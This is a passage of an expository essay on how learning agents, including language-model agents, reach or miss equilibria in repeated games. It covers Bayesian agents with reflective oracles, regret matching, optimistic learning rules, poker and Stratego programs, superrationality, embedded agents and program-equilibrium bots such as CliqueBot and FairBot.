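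So an agent that responds optimally is itself a program with access to the oracle. The set of all such programs therefore contains the best responses, which solves the problem that tit-for-tat caused in the small family. The set also contains every strategy that an ordinary computer could carry out.

Leike and colleagues' main result is for agents that must learn the rules of the game as well as the other agents' behaviour. Ordinary Bayesian agents can fail here even with a grain of truth. An agent may believe that some action could do permanent damage, so it never tries it and never finds out that it was safe. Leike and colleagues instead used agents based on Thompson sampling, which draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. The random draws make the agents explore enough to learn, and a group of them converges to an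 approximate Nash equilibrium in any environment that a computer could simulate.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later found that the 2016 paper had not properly solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The paper suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy their condition, but it gave no proof and did not explicitly construct the set of strategies. It also wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing construction, including a prior that gives every strategy in the set some weight. They prove that in any known, computable repeated game, Bayesian agents with this prior eventually play almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, agents that care little about future rounds come close to the even mix. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never has a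 positive reason to randomise. The randomness comes from how the oracle handles ties.

The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's third condition fails because the set contains strategies that randomise by consulting the oracle and have no deterministic counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can be any real number, so that exact ties have zero probability. Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs, and the oracle can shift the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

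These theorems have a high price, though. All the agents must use the same oracle. More than one reflective oracle is possible, and they can differ in how they treat ties and programs that never finish. Agents that share an oracle therefore already agree about the cases that reasoning leaves open. Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how to justify this assumption. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Copies of one AI system might also come close, but agents from different developers have no obvious way to get there. It is not very different from Aumann and Brandenburger's requirement that agents know each other's conjectures. (Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to agents that predict their own future choices, which is closer to the idea of reasoning from similarity.)

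The other problem is computing the answers. No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is "limit-computable". A program can produce approximations that get as close as you like to the right answer, but nobody can tell how long it has to run, because an answer may look settled for a long time and then change. When you calculate pi, by contrast, you can know when you have 20 correct digits.

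The theorems establish that mutually predicting Bayesian agents are possible in principle, but no developer could build them as described. At stage k, the search that Leike and colleagues use looks for consistent answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in steps of 1/2^k, and tests them by running each question's program for k steps. By stage ten there are about 10^30 possible sets of answers. The search builds on earlier stages, so it does not have to check them all, but answers that pass one stage can fail at a later one and force it to go back. An agent with a deadline would have to act on an approximation of unknown quality. The convergence theorems also put no limit on how many rounds the agents might need to converge.

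### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Kang bases the theory on agents that already exist. Language models choose their actions partly at random, and Kang cites experiments in which they did not reliably maximise their expected payoff, even when it was calculated from the probabilities they had stated. The agents in Kang's theory therefore draw one hypothesis about the partner from their current beliefs and play a best response to it, rather than to their beliefs as a whole, much as in Thompson sampling.

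Kang shows that the loss from this shortcut is at most the chance that two hypotheses drawn independently from the agent's beliefs would differ. If an agent assigns 90 percent probability to one hypothesis and 10 percent to another, that chance is 18 percent, so the agent loses at most 0.18 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. At 99 percent and 1 percent, it loses at most about 0.02. The loss approaches zero as the agent becomes certain of one hypothesis. Uncertainty between hypotheses also causes no loss if each of the agent's plans has the same payoff under all of them.

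The following theorem is close to Kalai and Lehrer's. If every agent eventually responds almost optimally to its beliefs and learns to predict the path of play, then with probability one, play ends up close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. For agents that sample, Kang guarantees this by assuming that each agent considers a finite list of strategies for its partner, that the list includes the partner's actual strategy, and that experience eventually rules out every alternative that would make a difference.

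So the grain of truth is an assumption here, whereas Wyeth and colleagues worked hard to construct one. The assumption is also stronger than it may seem, because the list must include the partner's whole procedure of sampling from its own changing beliefs, not just the simple strategy the partner finally settles on.

Kang also has to exclude some games. The economist Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that agents need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, which removes much of the conflict Nachbar found. He also identified a class of games, which he called MM*, where the conflict remains. A game is MM* if, for every player, the first of two payoffs is lower than the second. The first is the most the player can guarantee itself by fixing a single action when the others respond in their own best interest. The second is the lowest payoff to which the others can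 hold the player when it knows how they are randomizing.

In matching pennies, the first number is −1, because a player who fixes heads or tails loses 1 every time, and the second number is 0. This is true of both players, so Kang's theorem does not apply to matching pennies, the game at the centre of the impossibility results. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both numbers are 1, so the theorem can apply.

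Kang tested the idea by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, play each other in five repeated games. One was the prisoner's dilemma. The others were a coordination game in which the players prefer different meeting points ("battle of the sexes"), a pricing game with promotions and price wars, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk ("Samaritan"), and a game between a seller who chooses quality and a buyer who decides whether to buy ("lemons"). Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, after which there was a 75 percent chance of another round each time. Kang ran 20 matches per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

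The model chose its moves in three ways. In the first, it picked an action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted its partner's next move and then acted. In the third, the sampling method, it named a strategy its partner might be using, chosen from a list, and simulated play then showed which of the model's own candidate strategies would earn the most against that strategy.

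At first, Kang counted any play consistent with an equilibrium as a success. All three methods scored 100 percent in all five games, except that direct choice scored 0 percent in the lemons game. This standard is easy to meet, since even mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets it.

In the second, more demanding test, the prompt described a particular cooperative plan for each game and encouraged the agent to expect its partner to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan was to cooperate, answer a betrayal with three rounds of defection, and then resume cooperating. Agents using the sampling method kept to the plan at least 99.5 percent of the time in each of the five games, while the other two methods scored 0 in all of them. In a third test, Kang hid the payoffs, so each agent had to learn them from noisy private rewards. The table shows how often play followed the cooperative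 plan.

| Game | Sampling, payoffs known | Sampling, payoffs hidden | Predict next move, payoffs hidden | Direct choice, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Pricing | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Samaritan | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Lemons | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

All three methods had the same information about the game and the plan, so the gap comes from how each used it. This fits Kang's theory. An agent that predicts only the next move can be expected to reach an equilibrium of the single round, but it cannot weigh how a betrayal would hurt it later.

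The tests provide much weaker evidence on whether agents can learn to predict a stranger. The two players were copies of the same model, they worked from the same list of strategies, and the prompt described what to expect, so the experiment supplied the grain of truth. The results are good evidence that a small model with the right procedure can stick to a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. Kang describes the existing evidence on how well language models do with less help as mixed.

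### Learning about a population of strangers

Many AI agents will seldom meet the same partner twice. An agent that shops for its user, for example, might deal with thousands of different sellers. Fudenberg and He (2026) show in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* that prediction is easier in some ways under these conditions.

In their model, there is a large population for each role in a game, such as buyers and sellers. Every period, agents meet new opponents at random, and each sees only what happens in its own encounters. Some agents leave each period, and inexperienced ones replace them. Each agent believes that the populations it faces behave in a fixed way and tries to learn how they behave.

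In a repeated game between two learners, that belief would usually be wrong. Here it is right once the population has reached a steady state, because one agent among very many has no effect on the others' overall behaviour. This removes the feedback loop that made the players fail in Foster and Young's example. A population can also play the even mix in matching pennies without anyone choosing at random, if half its members show heads and half show tails.

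Agents can still fail to learn about some options because they never try them. Fudenberg and He give an example with two roads. The chance of a delay of 1 on road A equals the share of commuters who use it, while road B always has a delay of one-half. New commuters start out thinking that the chance of a delay on A is about three-quarters. If they care little enough about future trips (a discount factor below one-third), they all take B forever and never find out that A, being empty, would have no delay. More patient commuters think A is worth trying, and as their patience grows, the share using it approaches one-half, where the two roads are equally slow on average.

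Fudenberg and He prove that in a broad class of games, steady-state play approaches a Nash equilibrium as agents become more patient and stay in the population longer. Earlier versions of the theorem, from 1993 and 2018, required lifetimes to grow faster than patience, but the new version holds whichever grows faster.

The theorem still needs a condition on priors, though a much milder one than having to anticipate an opponent's exact strategy. Roughly, agents must start with an open mind about how often opponents take each action, and their beliefs about what an opponent does in one situation must not depend too strongly on what it does in another. (Formally, the prior's density must stay within constant factors of a product of independent Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of priors for unknown frequencies.)

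Play can stay away from Nash equilibrium even when the agents' priors give every possible behaviour some weight. Fudenberg and He construct a three-player game in which this can happen however patient and long-lived the agents are, because what they see in one situation makes them more and more reluctant to experiment in another.

None of this helps two agents that interact only with each other. Each affects what the other sees and does next, so neither can treat the other as a fixed population to sample from.

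## The case for simple learning rules that ignore the other side's reasoning

When two learners meet, each is wrong to treat the other as a fixed population, but the mistake can be harmless. An agent using fictitious play, a rule the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1949, makes this mistake. It counts how often its partner has taken each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. It needs no assumptions about what the partner wants or whether the partner is rational.

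Suppose both players in matching pennies use this rule, start with heads, and pick heads when the frequencies tie. The first player, who wants to match, shows heads for 3 rounds, then tails for 7, heads for 11, tails for 15, and so on. Each player treats the other as a biased coin. This is wrong throughout, yet each player's overall share of heads approaches one half, which is the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in zero-sum games, but Lloyd Shapley later found a three-action game outside that class in which it does not (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*).

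An opponent who knows that an agent uses fictitious play can predict its next move and win every round of matching pennies. The agent would then lose 1 a round, even though at least one of two fixed choices, always heads or always tails, would have at least broken even against the same moves.

### Regret matching

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action, if the other agents' moves had stayed the same. Under a "no-regret" rule, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round goes to zero.

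The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced one such rule, regret matching, in 2000. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a running total for each action of what that action would have earned minus what the agent actually earned. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, picking each with a probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it picks at random.

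Aumann's game of chicken is a good example. Both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if both push. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The table shows two agents, A and B, playing the game with one possible set of random draws.

| Round | Chance of yielding (A, B) | Moves (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | A's totals afterwards (yield, push) | B's totals afterwards (yield, push) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
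| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | push, push | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | yield, yield | 6, 6 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2/3, 2/3 | yield, push | 2, 7 | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1/2 | yield, yield | 6, 6 | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 1, 1/3 | yield, push | 2, 7 | 2, −2 | 0, 2 |

In round 1 both agents push and earn 0. Yielding would have earned either agent 2, so both yield in round 2 and earn 6. Pushing would have earned either one 7, which adds 1 to each agent's total for pushing. From round 6 on, A always yields and B always pushes, because each has only one positive total left and this won't change. They have reached a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's regret stays at 2, so its average regret per round goes to zero. B earns 7 a round and A earns 2 only because of a few random draws.

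The rule also protects an agent from opponents who don't use it. Suppose an agent's totals are 2 for yielding and 1 for pushing, so it yields with probability 2/3. Let D be the payoff from yielding this round minus the payoff from pushing. The total for yielding changes only if the agent pushes, so its expected change is D/3. The expected change in the total for pushing is −2D/3. Weighted by the current totals, the two changes cancel: 2 × D/3 − 1 × 2D/3 = 0.

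This works whatever the opponent does, provided the opponent cannot see the draw in advance. The sum of the squared positive totals therefore grows each round, on average, by at most the square of that round's change, which is at most 4 in chicken. After T rounds the sum is at most 4T on average, so expected regret is at most 2√T. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is 200, or 0.02 a round.

Fictitious play and regret matching are uncoupled learning rules, meaning that an agent's updates do not depend on the other agents' payoffs. Agents from different developers can therefore use them even if they have no way of finding out one another's payoffs.

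### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose every agent has a regret of at most R after T rounds, and one of those rounds is drawn at random. The distribution of joint actions in the drawn round is the average pattern of joint play, and each agent's expected payoff is its average payoff over the T rounds. If an agent committed to a fixed action before the draw, its expected payoff would be the average that this action would have earned against the same moves by the others. By the definition of regret, the agent could therefore gain at most R/T by committing.

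A pattern with no such gain is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium, which also requires that an agent have no reason to deviate after it learns its own part.

Closing that gap takes a stricter measure called swap regret. It compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned under the best rule for replacing actions, such as "every time I played a, play b instead". In the lottery, an agent told to play a can infer that the round was one of those in which it played a. Its gain from switching to b, multiplied by the chance of being told a, is the regret for that replacement divided by T. If swap regret is small, no replacement gains much, and average play is approximately a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure keeps a separate total for each replacement, and they proved that it leads to the set of correlated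 equilibria. (With only two actions, the coarse and the ordinary conditions coincide, so the plain version is enough in chicken.)

Aumann derived correlated equilibrium by assuming a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, but learning agents reach it without either. This is the strongest argument I know for simple rules, and it doesn't depend on any agent having a correct theory of another.

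Both conditions are still weaker than Nash equilibrium, where agents choose independently. Learners react to a shared history, so their actions can become correlated even if each randomises separately within a round. The coarse condition also permits actions that no rational agent would choose. Suppose each of two agents can play A, B or C. An agent that plays A or B earns 1 if the other plays the same action and 0 otherwise, while an agent that plays C loses 0.1 whatever the other does. If they spend a third of their rounds at each of A-A, B-B and C-C, they average about 0.63 per round. Committing to A or B would earn only about 0.33, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Low swap regret rules the pattern out, because replacing C with A would always help.

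Two-player zero-sum games are again the best case. When we add the two agents' regrets, their actual payoffs cancel, leaving the total they could gain by best-responding to each other's average strategy. If both regrets are low, the two average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### Predicting the next payoff

Against an opponent who chooses payoffs to hurt the learner, no rule can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than √T. Other learners are easier opponents because they usually change their strategies gradually. An "optimistic" rule exploits this by predicting the next round's payoffs and acting partly on the prediction. The simplest prediction is that the last round's payoffs will repeat, which amounts to counting them twice.

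Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, explain why this can help all the agents at once. An optimistic agent's regret is at most a fixed amount, plus a penalty for prediction errors, minus a credit for how much its own strategy changed. Its payoffs change only when the other agents change their strategies, so their credits can offset its penalties. This keeps the sum of all regrets small, but one agent's regret can still be large if another's is very negative.

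Keeping each agent's regret low took longer. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) lists the successive bounds for games with any number of players. Over T rounds, they grow with the fourth root of T (2015), the fourth power of log T (2021) and log T itself (2022). The order is a little misleading because, leaving other factors aside, the 2021 bound falls below √T only after some 200 billion rounds. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the fourth power of log T is about 36,000.

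*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, August 2026) removed the regret bound's dependence on the number of rounds, T. If every agent uses the paper's learning rule, each agent's total regret stays below a fixed number however long they play.

The rule improves its predictions by extrapolating trends in payoffs. Predicting that the last round's payoffs will repeat always lags behind a trend. Extrapolating from the last two rounds corrects the lag but exaggerates jitter. If an action's payoff alternates between 1 and −1, predicting a repeat is off by 2 each round, while extrapolating is off by 4. With N players, the rule needs N layers of extrapolation, and the worst-case error grows to 2^N.

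Liu and colleagues smooth the past payoffs instead. One running average tracks the payoffs, a second tracks the errors of the first, and so on for N layers. The prediction is the sum of the layers. With two players, each average gives half its weight to the newest observation. Suppose an action's payoff, measured relative to what the agent earned, starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 each round. In the fifth round the true value is 0.5, the smoothed prediction is about 0.47, and the last payoff is 0.4. On the alternating payoffs, the smoothed prediction is eventually off by only about 1.8. The smoothing keeps the worst-case amplification below 2.72 for any number of players.

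For two agents with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the constant is about 2 × 10^41, so the guarantee is empty for any number of rounds that agents could play. Liu and colleagues did not try to reduce it, but others soon did. In the same setting, the bound in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) is about 12,000, and Soleymani and Piliouras's is about 366. Soleymani and Piliouras use a form of regret matching that multiplies the weights by payoffs from the previous round only.

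Small details of a rule can matter a great deal. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, studied the best-known optimistic rule, which counts the last payoffs twice and learns at a fixed rate. A suitable rate keeps regret constant and modest in two-player games. They also constructed three-player games in which some player's regret is exponential in the number of actions. Play in these games falls into a cycle that repeats every four rounds, so the rule's prediction that the last payoffs will recur is always out of step with play. Ha and Luo avoid the problem by letting the learning rate vary, partly by slowing an agent's learning when it is doing unusually well.

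All these constant bounds require every agent to use the same rule. Each agent must also learn exactly what each of its actions would have earned on average against the others' mixed strategies, and a self-driving car at a crossing would not learn this. Copies of a program in training can meet both conditions. For agents that meet as strangers, the older √T guarantee applies, and Soleymani and Piliouras add a safeguard that preserves it against arbitrary opponents.

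Progress on swap regret has been similar. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, obtained a bound that is logarithmic in the number of rounds. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, credit a 2026 paper by Mai with a bound that is constant in the number of rounds. Mai's bound still grows with the number of strategies, though, and a game with many successive moves can have exponentially many strategies.

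### Poker and Stratego

In poker, a strategy has to specify what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets, so a program cannot keep a total for each complete strategy. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps separate totals for each situation a player can recognise, such as holding a king and facing a bet.

Suppose calling in this situation would earn one chip more, on average, than the program's current mix of calling and folding. Suppose also that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead there 10 percent of the time if the program did all it could to reach it. The total for calling then rises by 0.1. The program runs regret matching in every situation at once. Its regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets in each situation, so reducing those limits its regret for the whole game. In two-player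 poker, the average strategy therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Dagan and colleagues call the method "the engine behind superhuman poker programs". In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of it to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker that Parkes had in mind. Libratus then beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. In 2019, its successor Pluribus beat them at the six-player game, where low regret no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium.

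AI took longer to master Stratego. Each player has 40 pieces whose ranks stay hidden from the opponent until they clash, and a game can last up to 2,000 moves. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that reached a superhuman level for a few thousand dollars. It learned through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that it played 163 million games, with moves that led to wins becoming more frequent. This resembles regret matching but lacks its guarantees.

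Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses from game to game. He did not find enough to win the match, as we would expect if the strategy were close to equilibrium, although 20 games cannot establish that it was.

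Similar methods have worked elsewhere. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game that was trained with a plain form of self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that relies on search and achieved superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

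These successes support the case for simple rules, but the most prominent victories are in two-player zero-sum games, where an agent can safely ignore its opponent's reasoning. Ataraxos also does not ignore its opponent completely. A second neural network estimates what the hidden pieces are from how they have moved, which requires some assumption about how opponents play.

### What the averages leave out

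Regret holds the other agents' moves fixed, so it ignores how they would have reacted. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating against any given move. An agent whose regret is 200 after 10,000 rounds therefore cooperated in at most 200 of them. Against a partner that plays grim trigger, it will earn about 1 a round instead of 4, even though its regret is low. The Bayesian agents of the previous section could at least recognise that cooperating would earn more.

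The main objection is that the equilibrium guarantee concerns averages over time, but agents have to act now. The first player in the fictitious-play example shows heads about half the time in the long run, but shows tails in all 15 rounds from 22 to 36, which an observant opponent can exploit. Designers of game-playing programs can work around this. After training, a poker program can play its average strategy, which is safe in a two-player zero-sum game. The team behind Ataraxos made its updates smaller as training went on, partly to avoid cycling, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

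Neither remedy is easy to apply to agents that keep learning while they negotiate or trade. Outside zero-sum games, the average that forms an equilibrium describes the agents' joint play, so no agent can carry it out alone. The agents may never play that average in any single round, and low regret alone does not ensure that their strategies stop changing.

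## The case for reasoning from similarity

Agents that keep their regret low end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma because they treat their partner's moves as fixed. That assumption looks doubtful if the partner is a copy that always makes the same choice as the agent. Some theorists conclude that an agent facing a similar agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do and therefore cooperate.

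### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares rational choice to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren working separately will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. Likewise, if reason alone dictates a choice in the prisoner's dilemma, all rational players will make that choice. They will either all cooperate or all defect, and each of them does better if they all cooperate.

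Hofstadter calls players superrational if each relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on everyone's rationality, and so on. Standard game theory derives mutual defection from a similar-sounding assumption, common knowledge of rationality. But a player in the standard theory who considers switching assumes the others' choices stay fixed, while Hofstadter's players assume the others would have reasoned their way to the same switch.

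He tried the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 apiece, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Even some of the cooperators weren't reasoning from similarity. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

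Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted, very accurately, that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would earn him more against such a group. Assuming similarity had helped him predict the others' choices, but he still treated his own choice as separate from theirs. Hofstadter objects that people who calculate this way should expect everyone else to do the same.

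Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, as noted on the online forum LessWrong. Fourny (2017) formalised it for symmetric games, where every player has the same options and payoffs.

Thinking alike is much less useful when a game calls for different actions. At the crossing without a traffic light, two superrational drivers must go with the same probability g, so each expects a payoff of g(1 − g) − 100g². They do best when each goes once in 202 meetings, for an average payoff of about 0.0025 each, compared with one half each when they had the traffic light.

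### Does a twin's choice count as evidence?

Real partners are rarely exact copies, so the case for cooperating depends on how similar they are. Let q be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating earns 4 if the choices match and 0 if they don't, for an average of 4q. Defecting earns 1 if they match and 6 if they don't, for an average of 6 − 5q. Cooperating is therefore better if q is above two-thirds. If q is 0.9, cooperating earns 3.6 on average and defecting earns 1.5.

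With Hofstadter's payoffs, q would have to be above five-sevenths, or about 71 percent. Two of his friends picked at random would have made the same choice only 56 percent of the time.

The calculation allows the agent's forecast of its partner to change with its own choice. Causal decision theory does not, because it judges an action only by what it causes, and nothing the agent does now can affect its twin. Under this theory, the agent should assign the twin's cooperation a fixed probability p. Cooperating then earns 4p and defecting earns 1 + 5p, so defecting always earns 1 + p more. Defection is also the standard answer in game theory. One of Hofstadter's friends lost sleep over the problem and still defected, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

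Causal theorists also have good examples of how evidence can mislead. Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, while coffee itself is harmless. Giving up coffee might be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't reduce your risk of heart disease. Causal theorists see the same mistake in cooperating with a twin because your cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate.

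Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would be most glad to learn you had taken. Its defenders can reply that the coffee drinker's case differs from the twin's. The coffee drinker can learn about the gene from the craving, and after that the decision adds no information. A twin has no such earlier clue, because it is linked to its partner by reasoning it has not yet finished. If it holds p fixed, it has to imagine defecting while an exact copy in the same position cooperates, which cannot happen. Hofstadter makes a similar point about someone who corrects an answer from 49 to 39 before sealing the envelope. The correction changes what that person expects other people's envelopes to contain, without changing the answers inside them.

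Both sides accept that evidential twins earn 4 each and causal twins earn 1. Causal theorists reply that the situation rewards a certain kind of agent, and that by the time an agent chooses, it is too late to become one. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and language models are split over it too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models used superrational arguments more often in their reasoning as their similarity to the partner rose, but that some defected even at 100 percent similarity because they had no control over the partner.

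The problem is easier from a developer's position. A developer who writes one program to play both sides causes both choices, so even causal reasoning favours a program that cooperates with its copies. Two developers who each write a program are in an ordinary game with each other, and each would gain by switching to a program that defects, unless the other program can detect the switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) takes the developers' perspective to avoid the philosophical dispute.

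### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds evidential reasoning into Bayesian agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about the world outside it, while an embedded agent's hypotheses describe whole "universes" that include its own behaviour. When an embedded agent considers an action, it shifts its beliefs toward universes in which it takes that action. If many of those contain a similar agent, deciding to cooperate raises its estimate that its partner will cooperate. The agent must initially give each of its possible actions some probability, because it cannot update on an action it considers impossible.

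One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two embedded agents that care only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent thinks its partner is either an exact copy or an unrelated agent. Whatever the partner does, an agent lowers its own payoff by 1 by cooperating, while the partner's cooperation raises that payoff by 2. An agent should therefore cooperate once it thinks the partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

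Suppose both agents start with a 20 percent belief that they face a copy, and both defect at first. A copy was certain to match those moves, while an unrelated partner would have matched them only by luck, so each round of mutual defection raises the agents' belief that they face a copy. If an unrelated partner had a 30 percent chance of defecting in both of the first two rounds, the belief after two rounds is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45 percent. If the chance of defecting in all of the first three rounds was 20 percent, the belief after three rounds is about 56 percent, which is high enough that both agents cooperate from then on.

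But suppose 30 percent of unrelated agents would keep defecting forever. Then each agent's belief that the other is a copy never rises above 45 percent, and the agents never cooperate. In general, if m is the prior probability that an unrelated agent always defects against a defector, two copies eventually cooperate only if their initial belief that the other is a copy is above m/(1 + m), which is about 23 percent here.

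Meulemans and colleagues call both outcomes subjective embedded equilibria. Each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs about the universe, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on what would follow from moves that nobody makes. They judge any deviation using the same probabilities for how their strategies are related. If they agree that twins always choose alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, because a twin that considers defecting expects the other to defect too.

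In a Nash equilibrium, each agent instead assumes that the others would keep their strategies if it changed its own. The same is true in a correlated equilibrium, where a driver who ignores a red light still expects the other driver to go on green. Embedded agents who can infer nothing about others from their beliefs about themselves behave just like ordinary Bayesian agents.

Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to justify an agent's belief that it faces a copy of itself. Their ideal agent gives simpler universes more weight, roughly halving the weight for each extra bit in a universe's shortest description. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, it takes about 2,000 to describe two unrelated ones, but only a little more than 1,000 to describe an agent and its copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always links an agent's strategy to its surroundings,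 and that for some pairs the link is arbitrarily strong.

This falls well short of proving that copies will cooperate. The prior gives a copy more weight than any particular complicated stranger, but there are so many possible strangers that their combined weight may be greater. Meulemans and colleagues think Occam's razor supports a large initial belief in a copy, but their theorem doesn't show that this belief would exceed the threshold in a given game.

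The convergence results for embedded agents extend Kalai and Lehrer's. In an infinitely repeated game where everyone sees every move, embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also start with identical beliefs, their play comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

These guarantees become much weaker when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. Any set of deterministic strategies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs, because embedded agents, like ordinary Bayesian ones, may never try an action they expect to go badly. Embedded agents may also avoid deviating because they, unlike ordinary Bayesian agents, can treat deviating itself as evidence that they are in a bad universe.

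No computer could run the ideal agents, and like the agents with reflective oracles, they must all share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lack a grain of truth and leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

### Agents that read each other's code

Similarity can also support cooperation without evidential reasoning if agents can check that they are similar. In a program game, two people each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

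Theorists call his main example CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both people submit CliqueBot, each earns 4. If one of them switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the switcher earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A causal theorist can accept this argument, because changing one program causes the other to act differently.

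*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that superrationality requires more than CliqueBot's strategy, which punishes a partner that turns out to be different. Superrational players assume that they would still have been alike if they had chosen differently.

Program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it can secure when the other players try to minimize that payoff. This makes equilibrium selection harder. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is still a program equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In other games, some program equilibria are worse for everyone than the equilibria of the original game.

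CliqueBot is also very fragile. If one copy is in C++ and the other in Python, they will defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes. Two developers who implement the same idea slightly differently would have the same problem.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues offered a solution in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their agents are programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it isn't obvious that either will.

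Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Löb proved that whenever a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

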